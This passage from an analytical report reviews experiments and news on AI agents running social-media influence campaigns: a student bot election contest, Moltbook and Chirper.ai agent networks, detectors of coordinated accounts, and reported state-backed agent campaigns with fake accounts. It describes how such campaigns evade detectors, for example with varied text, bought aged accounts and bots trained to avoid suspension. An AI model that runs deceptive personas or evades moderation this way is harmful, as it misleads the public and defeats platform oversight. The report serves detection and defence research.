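The simulations described so far advance in steps, so it is hard to say how long any campaign lasted. Three purpose-built networks have run in real time for weeks or months, with thousands of accounts and millions of posts, and they are better evidence that model-driven accounts can stay active. But people set up these accounts and could often intervene, so a busy account's activity may reflect decisions made by its owner or the platform as much as by the agent.

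| | Capture the Narrative | Moltbook | Chirper.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The organisers, who gave each team a candidate | Nobody for the network as a whole; owners could set their own | Nobody |
| Who chose each action? | Students' programs and the models they called | Agents, owners and scripts, in unknown proportions | The model, from a fixed list |
| How long did it run? | Four weeks | 40 days in the longest dataset used here | About a year in the data |
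| Before what audience? | 4,000 simulated voters | Other agents, while people read along | Other agents |
| Against what opposition? | Rival teams | Rate limits, a spam filter and verification puzzles | No rival campaign |

### An election fought by student bots

*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a contest that the University of New South Wales ran in 2025. For four weeks, 108 teams from 18 Australian universities tried to sway a presidential election in a fictional country. The organisers assigned teams alternately to the left-leaning and right-leaning candidates. Each team could run up to 40 bots, plus one account that students operated by hand, on a working social network with replies, reposts and a trending page.

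The bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. Each team averaged roughly 2,300 posts per day, equal to the combined Twitter quota of about 47 Internet Research Agency staff. There could be as many as 4,320 bots, more than one for every voter, which is a far higher ratio of bots to voters than in IO Factory.

Running the bots didn't take much specialist experience. Half the students who answered a survey afterwards agreed that building a bot was easy, although three quarters of those asked had never used a social network's official programming interface. But most of them studied technical subjects, and students who had never used Python found it harder.

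### How the voters changed their minds

Each simulated voter began with a profile of 40 attributes, including age, employment, political alignment and opinions on various issues. The software moved the voter between activities such as browsing the feed, writing a post and reading the news. After each interaction, a partly random rule determined whether the voter's opinions or preferred candidate changed. Vassar and colleagues don't give the probabilities, so readers can't tell how easily the voters' views changed.

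The organisers also created simulated journalists and columnists, who based their stories partly on what they saw on the network, so a bot's claim could reach the voters again as news.

The organisers reported that the bots caused a swing of 1.78 percentage points, which changed the winner. The paper doesn't include this figure or describe an election without bots, so it is unclear how they calculated the swing. The method matters because the swing is small, equal to about 71 votes among 4,000 voters. If every voter had tossed a coin, two runs of the election would typically differ by about one point by chance. Voters with settled preferences would reduce that difference, while shared news coverage could increase it. A single rerun without bots would not be enough to rule out chance.

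Both candidates had the same number of teams, so even a reliable figure for the swing would show only how much more one side achieved than the other, not how persuasive the bots were. Two very effective campaigns could cancel each other out and leave little swing.

### Why volume paid

Teams earned points in two ways. The *engagement score* counted likes and reposts, with a bonus for posts that reached the platform's homepage. The *story score* was meant to measure influence. Whenever a voter changed an opinion or switched candidates, credit went to every team whose posts that voter had seen since the previous update. Changes close to election day counted for more, and teams also gained points when journalists quoted them or when their candidate led a weekly poll.

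Vassar and colleagues conclude that most teams favoured volume because the contest rewarded engagement. The story score probably encouraged it too, because the safest way to score was to keep something in front of every voter at all times. As the paper describes the rule, if a voter reads one excellent post from team A and 20 forgettable ones from team B, then switches candidate, both teams get credit. The paper doesn't mention any requirement that the switch favour the team's own candidate.

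The survey is less clear about how many teams made this choice. Only seven of the 44 students who described their strategy mentioned abandoning subtle influence for spam. Others described dividing bots into roles, copying trending content or testing different versions of news posts. The seven million posts are stronger evidence of a preference for volume than the survey answers, because only 83 students completed the final survey, compared with 256 at the start.

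Whatever the exact number, people decided to switch. Students watched a public leaderboard, worked out what improved their ranking and rewrote their programs, whereas an AI swarm would adapt to results by itself. The contest shows that small teams can keep cheap automation running for a month, but it doesn't show how the bots would have done if the students had stopped changing them after the first day.

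The bots faced active opposition, since half the teams were campaigning for the other candidate, but nobody was assigned to find and remove bots. Vassar and colleagues want to add that role to future contests. They also report that 59% of respondents could not tell rival bots from simulated voters, which overstates the result by combining the 27% who admitted difficulty with the 32% who gave a neutral answer. The question measured students' confidence rather than their accuracy, and the voters also ran on language models, so the answers are weak evidence about whether the bots could have passed for people.

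### Moltbook and its owners

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to files and tools on the owner's computer. One text file describes the agent's personality and another stores its memories. A scheduler, called the heartbeat, starts the agent at set intervals. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps posting or commenting.

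Within days, accounts on Moltbook were discussing their own consciousness, promoting a religion based on crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Screenshots spread worldwide, and many people took them as a sign that agents had begun to organise themselves.

But owners had a lot of influence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that human-written files set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules, and concludes that the agents are "not fully autonomous". Some owners specify nearly everything and others very little. An owner can also tell an agent to post something immediately. The same study found people running spam campaigns by getting around Moltbook's checks for agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which examined claims about identity on the site, acknowledges that it did not verify that every account was non-human.

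### Using timing to find the human

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that were following their schedules from agents that people were prompting. The reasoning is that a scheduler should produce fairly regular posts, while a person may prompt an agent at any hour. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

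Suppose two agents each wait four hours between posts on average. The first has gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, which gives a CoV of 0.18. The second has gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which gives 1.30. Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and considered anything in between ambiguous.

Li released two versions of the study, five days apart. The second covers a longer period and requires at least five posts per agent instead of three.

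| | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Agents with enough posts to classify | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Ambiguous | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The results depend on the period and the rules. Li's checks on the method also changed. In the first version, irregular agents were more likely to belong to X accounts with no followers, and their posts scored higher for promotion and other supposed signs of human involvement. Li presented this as confirmation that the timing method worked. In the second version, neither relationship appeared, and Li concluded that timing and content capture different aspects of human involvement. That could be true, and the second version used a cruder measure of content. But a check is weak evidence for a method if either result would have counted as support.

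Li then looked for where six viral themes first appeared, including consciousness, the crustacean religion and hostility to humans. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. In the first version, three began with irregular accounts, one with an ambiguous account, and two with accounts that had posted too rarely to classify. This is weaker evidence of human authorship than it may seem, because only about a quarter of the classifiable agents counted as autonomous. Four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about 29% of the time.

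Two methods also point to different conclusions about the consciousness theme. Li traced it to a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, from an account with irregular timing. The post appears to be by Dominus, an agent that Lewis (2026) examined in *Autoreflection* using a separate dataset. On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than anyone could type. Both findings could be right, because a program almost certainly posted the comments but its owner may still have told it what to write about.

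### The shutdown as an experiment

Li's main evidence for the timing method comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, by the study's count. When the site returned on 3 February, owners had to set up new login credentials for every agent. Li expected that owners who were actively prompting their agents would return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of all classified accounts.

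The outage may have produced some of this difference. An agent that posted exactly every four hours except during the outage, leaving 12 four-hour gaps and one of 44 hours, would have a CoV of about 1.5 and count as human-influenced. Li describes calculating the gaps from all of an account's posts. Unless the analysis excluded the outage, accounts that had posted before it and came back quickly would tend to look irregular no matter who ran them.

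The dates are also inconsistent. The methods section gives the afternoon of 31 January as the start of the outage, which would make it almost 68 hours long. The introduction gives 1 February, which fits the 44 hours. With either start date, the site should have been offline for all of 2 February, yet Li's data include 101 comments that four of the accounts made that day, and Lewis quotes a post from the same date. The outage may have been partial, or some of the recorded times may be wrong.

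The second version introduces a contradiction about which agents returned first after the restart. Li still reports that human-influenced agents did, but also writes that scheduled agents needed no manual setup and resumed before their owners re-engaged. Li uses this second claim to explain why 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February.

The shutdown was a good opportunity because it forced every owner to log in again at once, which researchers rarely see. A more convincing analysis would classify accounts using only their posts from before the shutdown and then compare how quickly each group returned.

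### Four accounts and a third of the comments

The clearest case of coordination on Moltbook involved four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of those in Li's first dataset. Almost all of their comments with a usable date were posted on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script.

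The 32% is a share of the comments Li collected, which according to the second version are 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments on Moltbook in its first two weeks. The accounts' share of all comments could be quite different. The second version also found that the comments from each of these accounts resembled one another less than an ordinary account's did. Li acknowledges that this fits poorly with a single operator, though one person could have used a varied set of instructions. Varied text is one of the properties of a swarm, and here it came from accounts whose timing strongly suggests a script.

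Ownership records did little to identify operators. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied 40 days of Moltbook activity and found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all linked to just one agent each. They concluded that the site had no bot farms. However, 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and one person can open many such accounts. By contrast, security researchers had found in Moltbook's exposed database that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

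### Irregular and still automated

Zerhoudi and colleagues also provide the most direct challenge to the timing method. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of the 40 days, 99 had irregular timing, yet these agents were plainly automated. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a typical gap of 0.012 seconds between them. It worked in bursts separated by long pauses, a pattern that produces a high CoV.

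This finding means that irregular timing doesn't prove a person wrote the posts. It doesn't directly refute Li, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and used a slightly different threshold. Li was also looking for people who prompt agents, and a person could have started each burst.

An agent can post irregularly for many ordinary reasons. Lewis lists replies to mentions, limits on how often a program can contact the site, laptops that shut down and owners who run out of paid model usage. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes and restarted some sessions by hand after technical problems. Those restarts involved a person but gave the agents no new ideas about what to post.

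On 5 February, Moltbook also changed its checklist so that agents were supposed to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. An agent that followed these instructions by posting every four hours for five days and every half hour for the next five would have a CoV of about 1.2. Li's second dataset runs from late January to 10 February, so it includes this change.

Regular timing is better evidence, since few people would post on the half hour all day and night for a week. But it shows only that a scheduler started the agent. As Li recognises, an owner could have instructed it to promote the same cryptocurrency on every run.

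Lewis looks for posts made too close together for a person to have written them, and for accounts that produce far more than a person could write. One agent, eudaemon_0, published 6,224 comments and 310 posts in 11 days, including two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. This is strong evidence that software produced and posted the text. Lewis also argues that the agent picked up ideas from others and carried them forward, which is harder to establish from public posts.

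One of those ideas was *isnad*, the chain of named people through whom an Islamic tradition has been passed down, which scholars check link by link. An agent called AI-Noon introduced the term on Moltbook and eudaemon_0 popularised it, and agents began using it for checking who had written and reviewed a piece of software. Other accounts used it in more than 4,600 posts and comments, most of which named neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0. AI-Noon worked for a Muslim household in Singapore, and its setup included Sufi traditions and prayer reminders. The idea may well have spread without anyone directing it, but the way a person configured AI-Noon probably helped bring it to Moltbook.

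### The platform's own instructions

Moltbook's operators also made decisions that affected what agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to compare activity before and after six changes. When the site limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average new agent's first-day actions fell from 33 to four. Around 1 March, the operators added a checklist with an instruction not to post merely because some time had passed, and posts fell from about 33,900 a day to 17,600.

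The limit on new agents may show only that the software blocked further actions. The March change is more informative because it seems to have worked through instructions that agents read. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, though, on a site whose membership was changing quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues also argue that agents ignore general advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. Their evidence on upvoting is thin, since an explicit instruction raised the share of comments with an upvote only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

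The platform could also start a trend. Before the breach, 17.2% of posts contained phrases such as "my human". Li found the phrase in Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, although it looked like a custom the agents had developed among themselves.

Although the dataset covers 40 days, 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped more than two days before the end. Most of Moltbook's activity therefore came from a changing set of agents, unlike a swarm whose accounts keep the same identities for months.

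### A year without a campaign

Chirper.ai offers a longer record with less day-to-day human involvement. It resembles X, but language models run all its accounts. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) explains that a person writes an account's description and then watches while the model chooses whether to post, follow, like or comment. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 of these agents made between April 2023 and May 2024. The agents had memories of their past activity but no shared goal.

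Over time, the agents' posts drifted from their starting descriptions and became more like their neighbours' posts. Similarity between connected accounts rose about sixfold in a year, including among agents that started without a description. Agents already tended to follow accounts similar to themselves, so Hashemi and Macy tracked how similarity changed after a connection formed. They interpret the increase as consistent with social influence but don't claim to have established the cause. A change that affected all agents, such as a new underlying model, could also have made neighbours more alike. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which used a larger dataset from the same site, reports that agents ran on several models during this period.

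The agents' posts also became easier for a commercial detector to identify as AI-written as the year went on. If the same happened in an influence operation, its accounts would become more alike and easier to spot the longer they ran.

Still, a campaign's agents may not drift in the same way. Chirper.ai's agents had no reason to stick to a message, whereas IO Factory's operators get regular reminders of theirs. Chirper.ai's models also date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Chirper.ai does show that accounts can stay active for months while moving away from what their creators wrote.

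It also casts doubt on using a post's content to tell whether a human directed it. "Humans" was among the ten most popular topics on Chirper.ai, with hashtags both for killing all humans and for saving humanity. The topic had little connection to the agents' descriptions. Li thought similar hostility on Moltbook was probably staged by humans, partly because it became rarer after the shutdown. That may be right, but agents on Chirper.ai produced such posts without anyone prompting each one.

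### What would reveal who decided

None of the public signals can identify the person or program behind a decision, because very different arrangements can produce the same post. Suppose an agent praises a candidate every four hours for a month. Its owner might have written the message and set the schedule, or given it a broad political goal and left it alone. An observer would see the same posts at the same times in both cases. A high volume of posts doesn't distinguish them either, since both arrangements can produce as many as the owner can afford.

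Li suggests testing the timing method on agents for which researchers already know how much a person was involved. Researchers could do this fairly easily by running 100 agents on a purpose-built network, prompting some by hand, giving others detailed orders in advance and leaving the rest with only a general goal. They could then check whether timing, wording or replies distinguished the three groups. The agents with detailed orders would probably be the hardest to identify, because a person would have made most of the decisions before the first post appeared.

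The best evidence about an account that is already running would be the instructions its owner wrote, any later edits to them, and a log of what the agent read before it acted. IO Factory keeps records of this kind for its simulated campaigns. On a public network, these records are private and usually stored on the owner's computer or with the company that supplies the model.

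## What live platforms contain that the simulations left out

The six questions used to describe the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign also show how four of the main demonstrations since then differ from it.

| Question | Orlando and colleagues | IO Factory | Capture the Narrative | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The researchers | The researchers | The organisers, who gave each team a candidate | Nobody for the site as a whole; owners could set their own |
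| Who chose each action? | The agents, perhaps partly by random draw | The agents, from the actions allowed in each phase | Students' programs and the models they called | Agents, owners and scripts, in unknown proportions |
| How long did it run? | 50 rounds, or 300 in the larger version | Ten phases, counted in steps that don't correspond to days | Four weeks | 40 days in the longest dataset used here |
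| On what platform? | A simulation of X | A simulation built on OASIS | A working social network made for the contest | A working forum made for AI agents |
| Before what audience? | 40 simulated users, or 400 | 10,000 simulated users, or 100,000 | 4,000 simulated voters | Other agents, while people read along |
| Against what opposition? | Simulated users who disagreed | None | Rival teams | Rate limits, a spam filter and verification puzzles |

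In the first three, nobody had the job of finding and removing the campaign's accounts. Moltbook had some automatic defences, but they didn't face a single campaign that thousands of agents were trying to keep going.

### Opening an account and building a history

In the two simulations, the software gives operators their accounts, and Capture the Narrative and Moltbook both allowed bots. We can therefore learn little from these tests about how many accounts agents could open on a platform that bans bots, or how many would pass a phone number or identity document check.

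A new bot account also has no history, which can reveal that it is a bot. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two ways of classifying 2,432 Twitter accounts that reviewers had labelled as human or bot. One used the account's age, follower counts, profile completeness and username format, while the other used only the text of its biography and one post.

Katyal scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human account. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The classifier using account history scored 0.977, the one using text scored 0.830, and one using both scored 0.981. When Katyal altered the bots' posts to look statistically more like people's, as a language model might, the text classifier got worse. The history classifier barely changed, as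 expected, since it doesn't use the posts.

These scores probably exaggerate how well account history would work against a new campaign. The human accounts were unusually prominent: 46% had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and a typical one had nearly 10,000 followers. A new bot is much easier to tell from a well-known journalist than from someone who joined last week. The test also didn't cover older accounts that an operation might buy or steal.

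### Removing accounts

One experiment did include both real people and a platform that suspended accounts. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed five days of activity on DartPost, a purpose-built network that resembles Twitter. It had 225 accounts for recruited participants and 80 for bots, which ran four campaigns on subjects such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. An automatic detector scanned all the accounts from time to time, checking how often they posted, how quickly they gained followers and their position in the network.

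The bots were reinforcement-learning programs rather than language-model agents. They were trained with rewards, which they earned for gaining influence and lost when the detector suspended an account. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how an agent like IO Factory's manager would handle losing accounts. It does show that researchers can test a campaign against suspensions and real people without putting it on a public platform.

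The setting still differed greatly from ordinary social media. Only 86 of the 225 recruits took an active part, and 32 took part every day. The researchers also paid bonuses for spotting bots accurately, which gave recruits an unusual reason to be alert.

### People who answer back

Most of the demonstrations allowed disagreement. But an opponent on a live platform can also report an account, compare it with others and tell a journalist. A suspicious user could not get an operator removed in either simulation.

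DartPost participants could report accounts in a daily survey, and the accounts they reported were more likely to be bots. Bots made up 17% of accounts with no reports, about 47% of those with one, 63% of those with two, and 86% of those with four, although only seven accounts had exactly four.

The main weakness was coverage, since participants reported only 42 of the 80 bots. They didn't improve measurably over the five days, perhaps because nobody told them whether their reports were right. La Gatta and colleagues found that combining people's reports with automatic detection worked better than either alone.

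Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators might welcome exposure, because news of a hidden campaign makes people doubt what they read. They also warn that people could discredit real users by accusing them of being bots. A simulation that only counted deleted accounts would not measure either effect.

### Ranking systems that change

Orlando and colleagues used the same feed rules in every round, and IO Factory's campaigns ran under the same feed rules as their baselines, so neither study tested what happens when the rules change.

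A company that runs a live platform can change the platform's rules at any time, as Moltbook's operators did repeatedly. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI-written posts flood people's feeds, ranking systems may start to favour accounts that are verified, already famous or widely followed. That would lower the ranking of a network of new personas, however well they wrote, but also that of ordinary users.

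This is only a forecast, but IO Factory could test it. Olejnik and colleagues made its feed and discovery rules adjustable, so researchers could change them halfway through a campaign and see whether the manager detected the change and how much reach the campaign lost.

### Competition for attention

In 2016, the average respondent's feed had far more posts from news media than from the Russian agency. The amount of competition also changes suddenly, which simulations have trouble reproducing.

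For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. They then simulated 100 of the channels, using a language model to play each one based on its description and examples of its real posts. The news in the simulation came from official sources' real messages.

On 13 June, the first day of the Iran–Israel war, the real channels' posts about the region's conflicts rose to 10.6 times their median for the previous week. Nobody told the simulated channels that a war had begun. Their posts on the subject still rose, but only to 2.2 times the median, or 3.0 times in a revised version.

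The simulated channels also posted too much about the conflict overall. It was the subject of 52% of their posts over three months, compared with 27% of the real channels' posts. They were more likely to forward the same messages as each other, too. In the simulation, 3.2% of forwarded messages reached four or more channels, compared with 1.1% in reality.

If other simulations have the same faults, they make a campaign's job look easier than it is. The simulated audience pays too much attention to the main subject and shares too much of what it sees, and sudden events crowd out the campaign's posts less than they would in reality. However, these results come from one model and one subject, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran the three-month simulation only once.

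### How to detect coordinated accounts

Detectors of coordination look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. They use three main kinds of evidence:

- *Timing*: the accounts repeatedly post at the same moments.
- *Content*: they share the same text or links, or keep making the same point in different words.
- *Network*: they follow, mention or re-share each other, or re-share the same posts.

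Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Two news channels that cover the same war will often post similar things at similar times, and busy channels will do so more often than quiet ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore adjust for volume when they score a pair of channels:

score = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by the first channel × posts by the second)

Suppose two news channels post 400 messages each and have 20 matches. Their score is 20/400, or 0.05. Two small channels that post 40 messages each and also have 20 matches score 20/40, or 0.5, which is much more suspicious. A channel's overall score is the sum of its scores with the five channels it matches most closely.

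To test the detectors, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a model write posts for 20 fictional campaigns of five to 20 channels each. They mixed these posts into the recorded Telegram data without publishing anything on Telegram, and they knew which channels belonged to each campaign.

| What the detector compares | AUC when the campaign shows this pattern clearly | AUC when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.53 |
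| Posting times | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Links | 1.00 | About 0.5 |
| Meaning | 1.00 | 0.87 to 0.94 |

Each of the three simpler detectors relies on a habit of older bot networks and does no better than guessing when a campaign lacks that habit. The detector that compares meaning uses sentence embeddings, as Orlando and colleagues did, and it found every campaign that posted its message often, including those that mixed English and Russian.

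Less active campaigns were much harder to find than an AUC of 0.87 suggests. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of ordinary ones. With ten campaign channels and up to 195 ordinary ones, that is up to about 32 false alarms for eight correct detections. For the more active campaigns, the false alarm rate was at most 0.3%.

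The false alarms were also unevenly spread. In the hardest case, the detector flagged 30% of the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis classed as alternative geopolitics but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies look coordinated even when nobody is coordinating them. A platform that deleted everything above the threshold would silence some political communities much more than others.

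### Detection inside a simulation

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also put campaigns into their simulated version of Telegram, where the detectors failed almost completely. For the same kind of campaign, the AUC of the detector that compares meaning fell from 1.00 to about 0.6.

The campaign's posts made up a smaller share of its channels' output in the simulation, which explains part of the drop. The larger problem was that even with no campaign present, the typical simulated channel scored about 40 times higher for coordination than the typical real one. The simulated channels all ran on one model and reacted to the same news, so they kept writing nearly the same posts.

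Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors on simulated swarms, but the results could mislead if the simulated users all sound alike. A campaign might escape detection only because it resembles everyone around it, and the same detector might work well on real data. Researchers would need to check that their simulated public is as varied as a real one before concluding that a detector works or fails.

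When ordinary channels in the simulation could see the campaign's posts, some began to repeat its claims in their own words. In each of two runs, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had done this. Similar content alone can't distinguish a campaign's members from the people it has persuaded, and this problem could also affect real platforms.

### Detecting one account at a time

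Other detectors assess each account separately, and some have very high reported accuracy on accounts run by language models. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profile details, activity patterns and the output of two tools that estimate whether a model wrote a text. To measure how repetitive an account's behaviour is, it converts the account's history into a string of letters, in which each letter stands for an original post, a repost or a reply. It then compresses the string, because a repetitive sequence shrinks more than a varied one.

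TRACE-Bot classified 98.46% of accounts correctly in one dataset and 97.50% in another. One of these datasets was BotSim-24, from Qiao and colleagues, whose own best method had reached 89.9%.

Even an error rate of about 1.5% would be a problem on a platform where bots are rare. Suppose one account in 100 is a bot and the detector is equally accurate on bots and people. Among 10,000 accounts, it would flag about 98 of the 100 bots, but also about 152 of the 9,900 people. Most of the flagged accounts would belong to real users.

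Detectors can also perform much worse on unfamiliar bots. La Gatta and colleagues tested other researchers' detectors on the DartPost accounts, without using any DartPost data to train or prompt them. The detectors' accuracy ranged from 39% to 56%. One labelled every account a bot and was right 51% of the time, so about half of the accounts in this comparison must have been bots.

Training on DartPost data improved bot detection. La Gatta and colleagues measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that get flagged, and has a maximum of 1. A retrained language model scored 0.749, not much higher than the 0.678 scored by a detector that flagged every account.

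These bots had learned to avoid a detector, while TRACE-Bot's test accounts came from existing datasets and couldn't react to one, so the two results are compatible. The DartPost result is probably the better guide to the first days of a new campaign, when the platform has no labelled examples of the campaign's accounts.

Language models can also help defenders. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that detectors using them improved F1 by up to nine percentage points on TwiBot-22, a large collection of Twitter accounts. But most of the bots in that collection are traditional ones.

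### Defenders also practised on recordings

Defenders have long used static tests. In early 2015, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a four-week contest to find bots that were trying to influence discussion of vaccines on Twitter. *The DARPA TWITTER BOT CHALLENGE* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes how six teams searched for 39 bots in a recording of 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets. The teams didn't know how many bots there were. They gained a point for each correct guess, lost a quarter point for each wrong one, and earned a bonus for finishing early.

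Success in finding the bots depended heavily on the method. The company Sentimetrix found every bot by day 16 of 28, with one wrong guess. The University of Southern California found them all by day 22, with no wrong guesses. Georgia Tech found 38 of the bots but wrongly flagged 56 other accounts.

Sentimetrix began by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand and found four bots. It then looked for accounts that were similar or connected to those four, which led to 25 more. It now had enough examples to train a classifier, which found the remaining ten. The approach worked because bots tended to follow each other and their makers had generated many of them with the same programs.

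The contest was easier than defending a live platform. The teams knew the topic and which side the bots supported, and they learned immediately whether each guess was right. The bots' activity was also prerecorded, so they couldn't change their behaviour after a team found one. In IO Factory, the campaign can adapt but nobody is trying to stop it, so neither it nor the contest shows what happens when both sides can respond.

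### Staying active for months

A successful demonstration shows that agents can do something at least once under particular conditions, but not how often they would succeed or for how long. That reliability matters a great deal to a campaign that depends on lasting identities, because small daily risks add up.

Suppose that an account has a 99% chance of surviving each day. Its chance of lasting 180 days is

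0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. The same account would have a 95% chance of getting through a five-day experiment and a 75% chance of getting through a four-week contest. To have an even chance of lasting 180 days, it would need to survive each day with a probability of about 99.6%. A short test with a few accounts could hardly tell 99% from 99.6%, although the difference would decide whether most of the accounts were still there after six months.

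The 99% figure is invented, and a real account's risk of removal wouldn't be constant. It might be high just after registration, or jump when the platform updates its detector. An account might also fail without being removed, by losing its login, contradicting its backstory, or posting something that makes people suspicious. We can't estimate from IO Factory's completed runs how often an unsupervised agent would make mistakes, because the controller screens every action.

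Linked accounts don't fail independently. If ten accounts each had a 16% chance of lasting 180 days and survived or failed independently, the chance that at least one would last would be about 83%. If discovering one always exposed the other nine, that chance would be only 16%. The DARPA contest was close to the second case, since identifying four bots led to the discovery of 25 more. Accounts can also share a point of failure unrelated to detection. After Moltbook's security breach, every owner had to set up new login credentials.

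An operation can replace accounts it loses, so it may outlast any one of them, but each replacement starts with no followers, no reputation and little history. A campaign that keeps replacing accounts may still post a lot, but it would struggle to build the long-standing personas that Schroeder and colleagues describe.

### Why the simulations may understate ability

Most of these omissions make agents look more effective than they would be on a live platform. Other features of the experiments probably have the opposite effect.

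Both simulations mainly used mid-sized open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. Smaller models did worse in Orlando and colleagues' tests, so stronger ones might well do better.

The operators could also choose only from a fixed list of actions on a single platform, whereas a swarm, as Schroeder and colleagues define it, can work across several. By late 2026, consumers could buy agents that browsed the web, wrote email and made purchases through real accounts. These products show that agents can operate ordinary websites, which the simulations never required. But they work openly for the account's owner, so they don't show that an agent could keep hundreds of false identities going.

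Opposition on real platforms can also be weak. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that Telegram moderates little and publishes no data on takedowns. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue, which gives companies a reason not to search too hard for them. A simulation without moderators may therefore model some platforms reasonably well and others poorly.

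The existing experiments don't show whether the missing obstacles or the missing abilities matter more. Adding only one of them to a simulation could make its results less realistic, because the two omissions may currently bias the results in opposite directions and offset each other. A more useful test would give the operators a stronger model and better tools, and have a separate team try to find them and delete their accounts.

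## AI-run influence operations found on real platforms

On 18 September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents for nearly every part of an influence campaign, with little human involvement. The campaigns ran on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, where they faced real users and moderators, which most of the simulations lacked. Unnamed US officials supplied the main claims. If the officials are right, agents have already done on live platforms much of what IO Factory's agents did in a simulation.

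### What the officials described

The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the investigation. The groups downloaded and modified Chinese open-weight models, then used them to build agents. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with false information about politics and current events. Together, the campaigns had thousands of accounts.

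The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a news agency's summary of the same investigation, adds that the agents coordinated their messages and interactions. It describes the campaigns as "relatively crude" but significant, because they showed that freely available models can automate work that used to take many people.

The two summaries differ on how much the agents did. According to one, they handled every stage of a campaign, and according to the other, nearly the entire process. "Nearly the entire process" could mean that people only restarted the agents after a crash, or that they chose each week's message, which would be a much larger contribution.

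### Who has gone on record

Outsiders can't check how the officials established that agents rather than people opened the accounts. The claim still deserves some weight because intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers all investigated the activity. They traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and the Israeli ones to two private firms.

Kyle Crichton, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the newspaper that agents can blend in and look more like human users. He was speaking about agents in general, so his comment doesn't confirm what these particular agents did.

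According to the investigation, IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, ran about 1,000 AI-powered accounts that posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, denies that this was an influence campaign and calls it defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. But he confirms that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, and handed them to autonomous agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. He says the agents left comments to boost engagement, without much success.

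Sellek has a reason to play down the effect, since the company says it doesn't run influence campaigns. But this is an operator's own statement that agents controlled accounts on real platforms, which is better evidence than an outsider's inference from the posts.

The IntelEye case also complicates the claim that agents opened the accounts, because IntelEye bought them. Other operators could do the same. Meta reported in August that it had acted against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that were mass-produced in Pakistan. It thinks somebody was storing them to use once they had aged. An operation that can buy old accounts doesn't need agents that can open new ones, and it avoids some of the suspicion that new accounts attract.

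It is unclear why nine in ten of IntelEye's accounts didn't work. They may already have been useless when the company bought them, in which case the failures tell us nothing about the agents. But if the platforms suspended them after the agents took over, the platforms were countering the operation easily.

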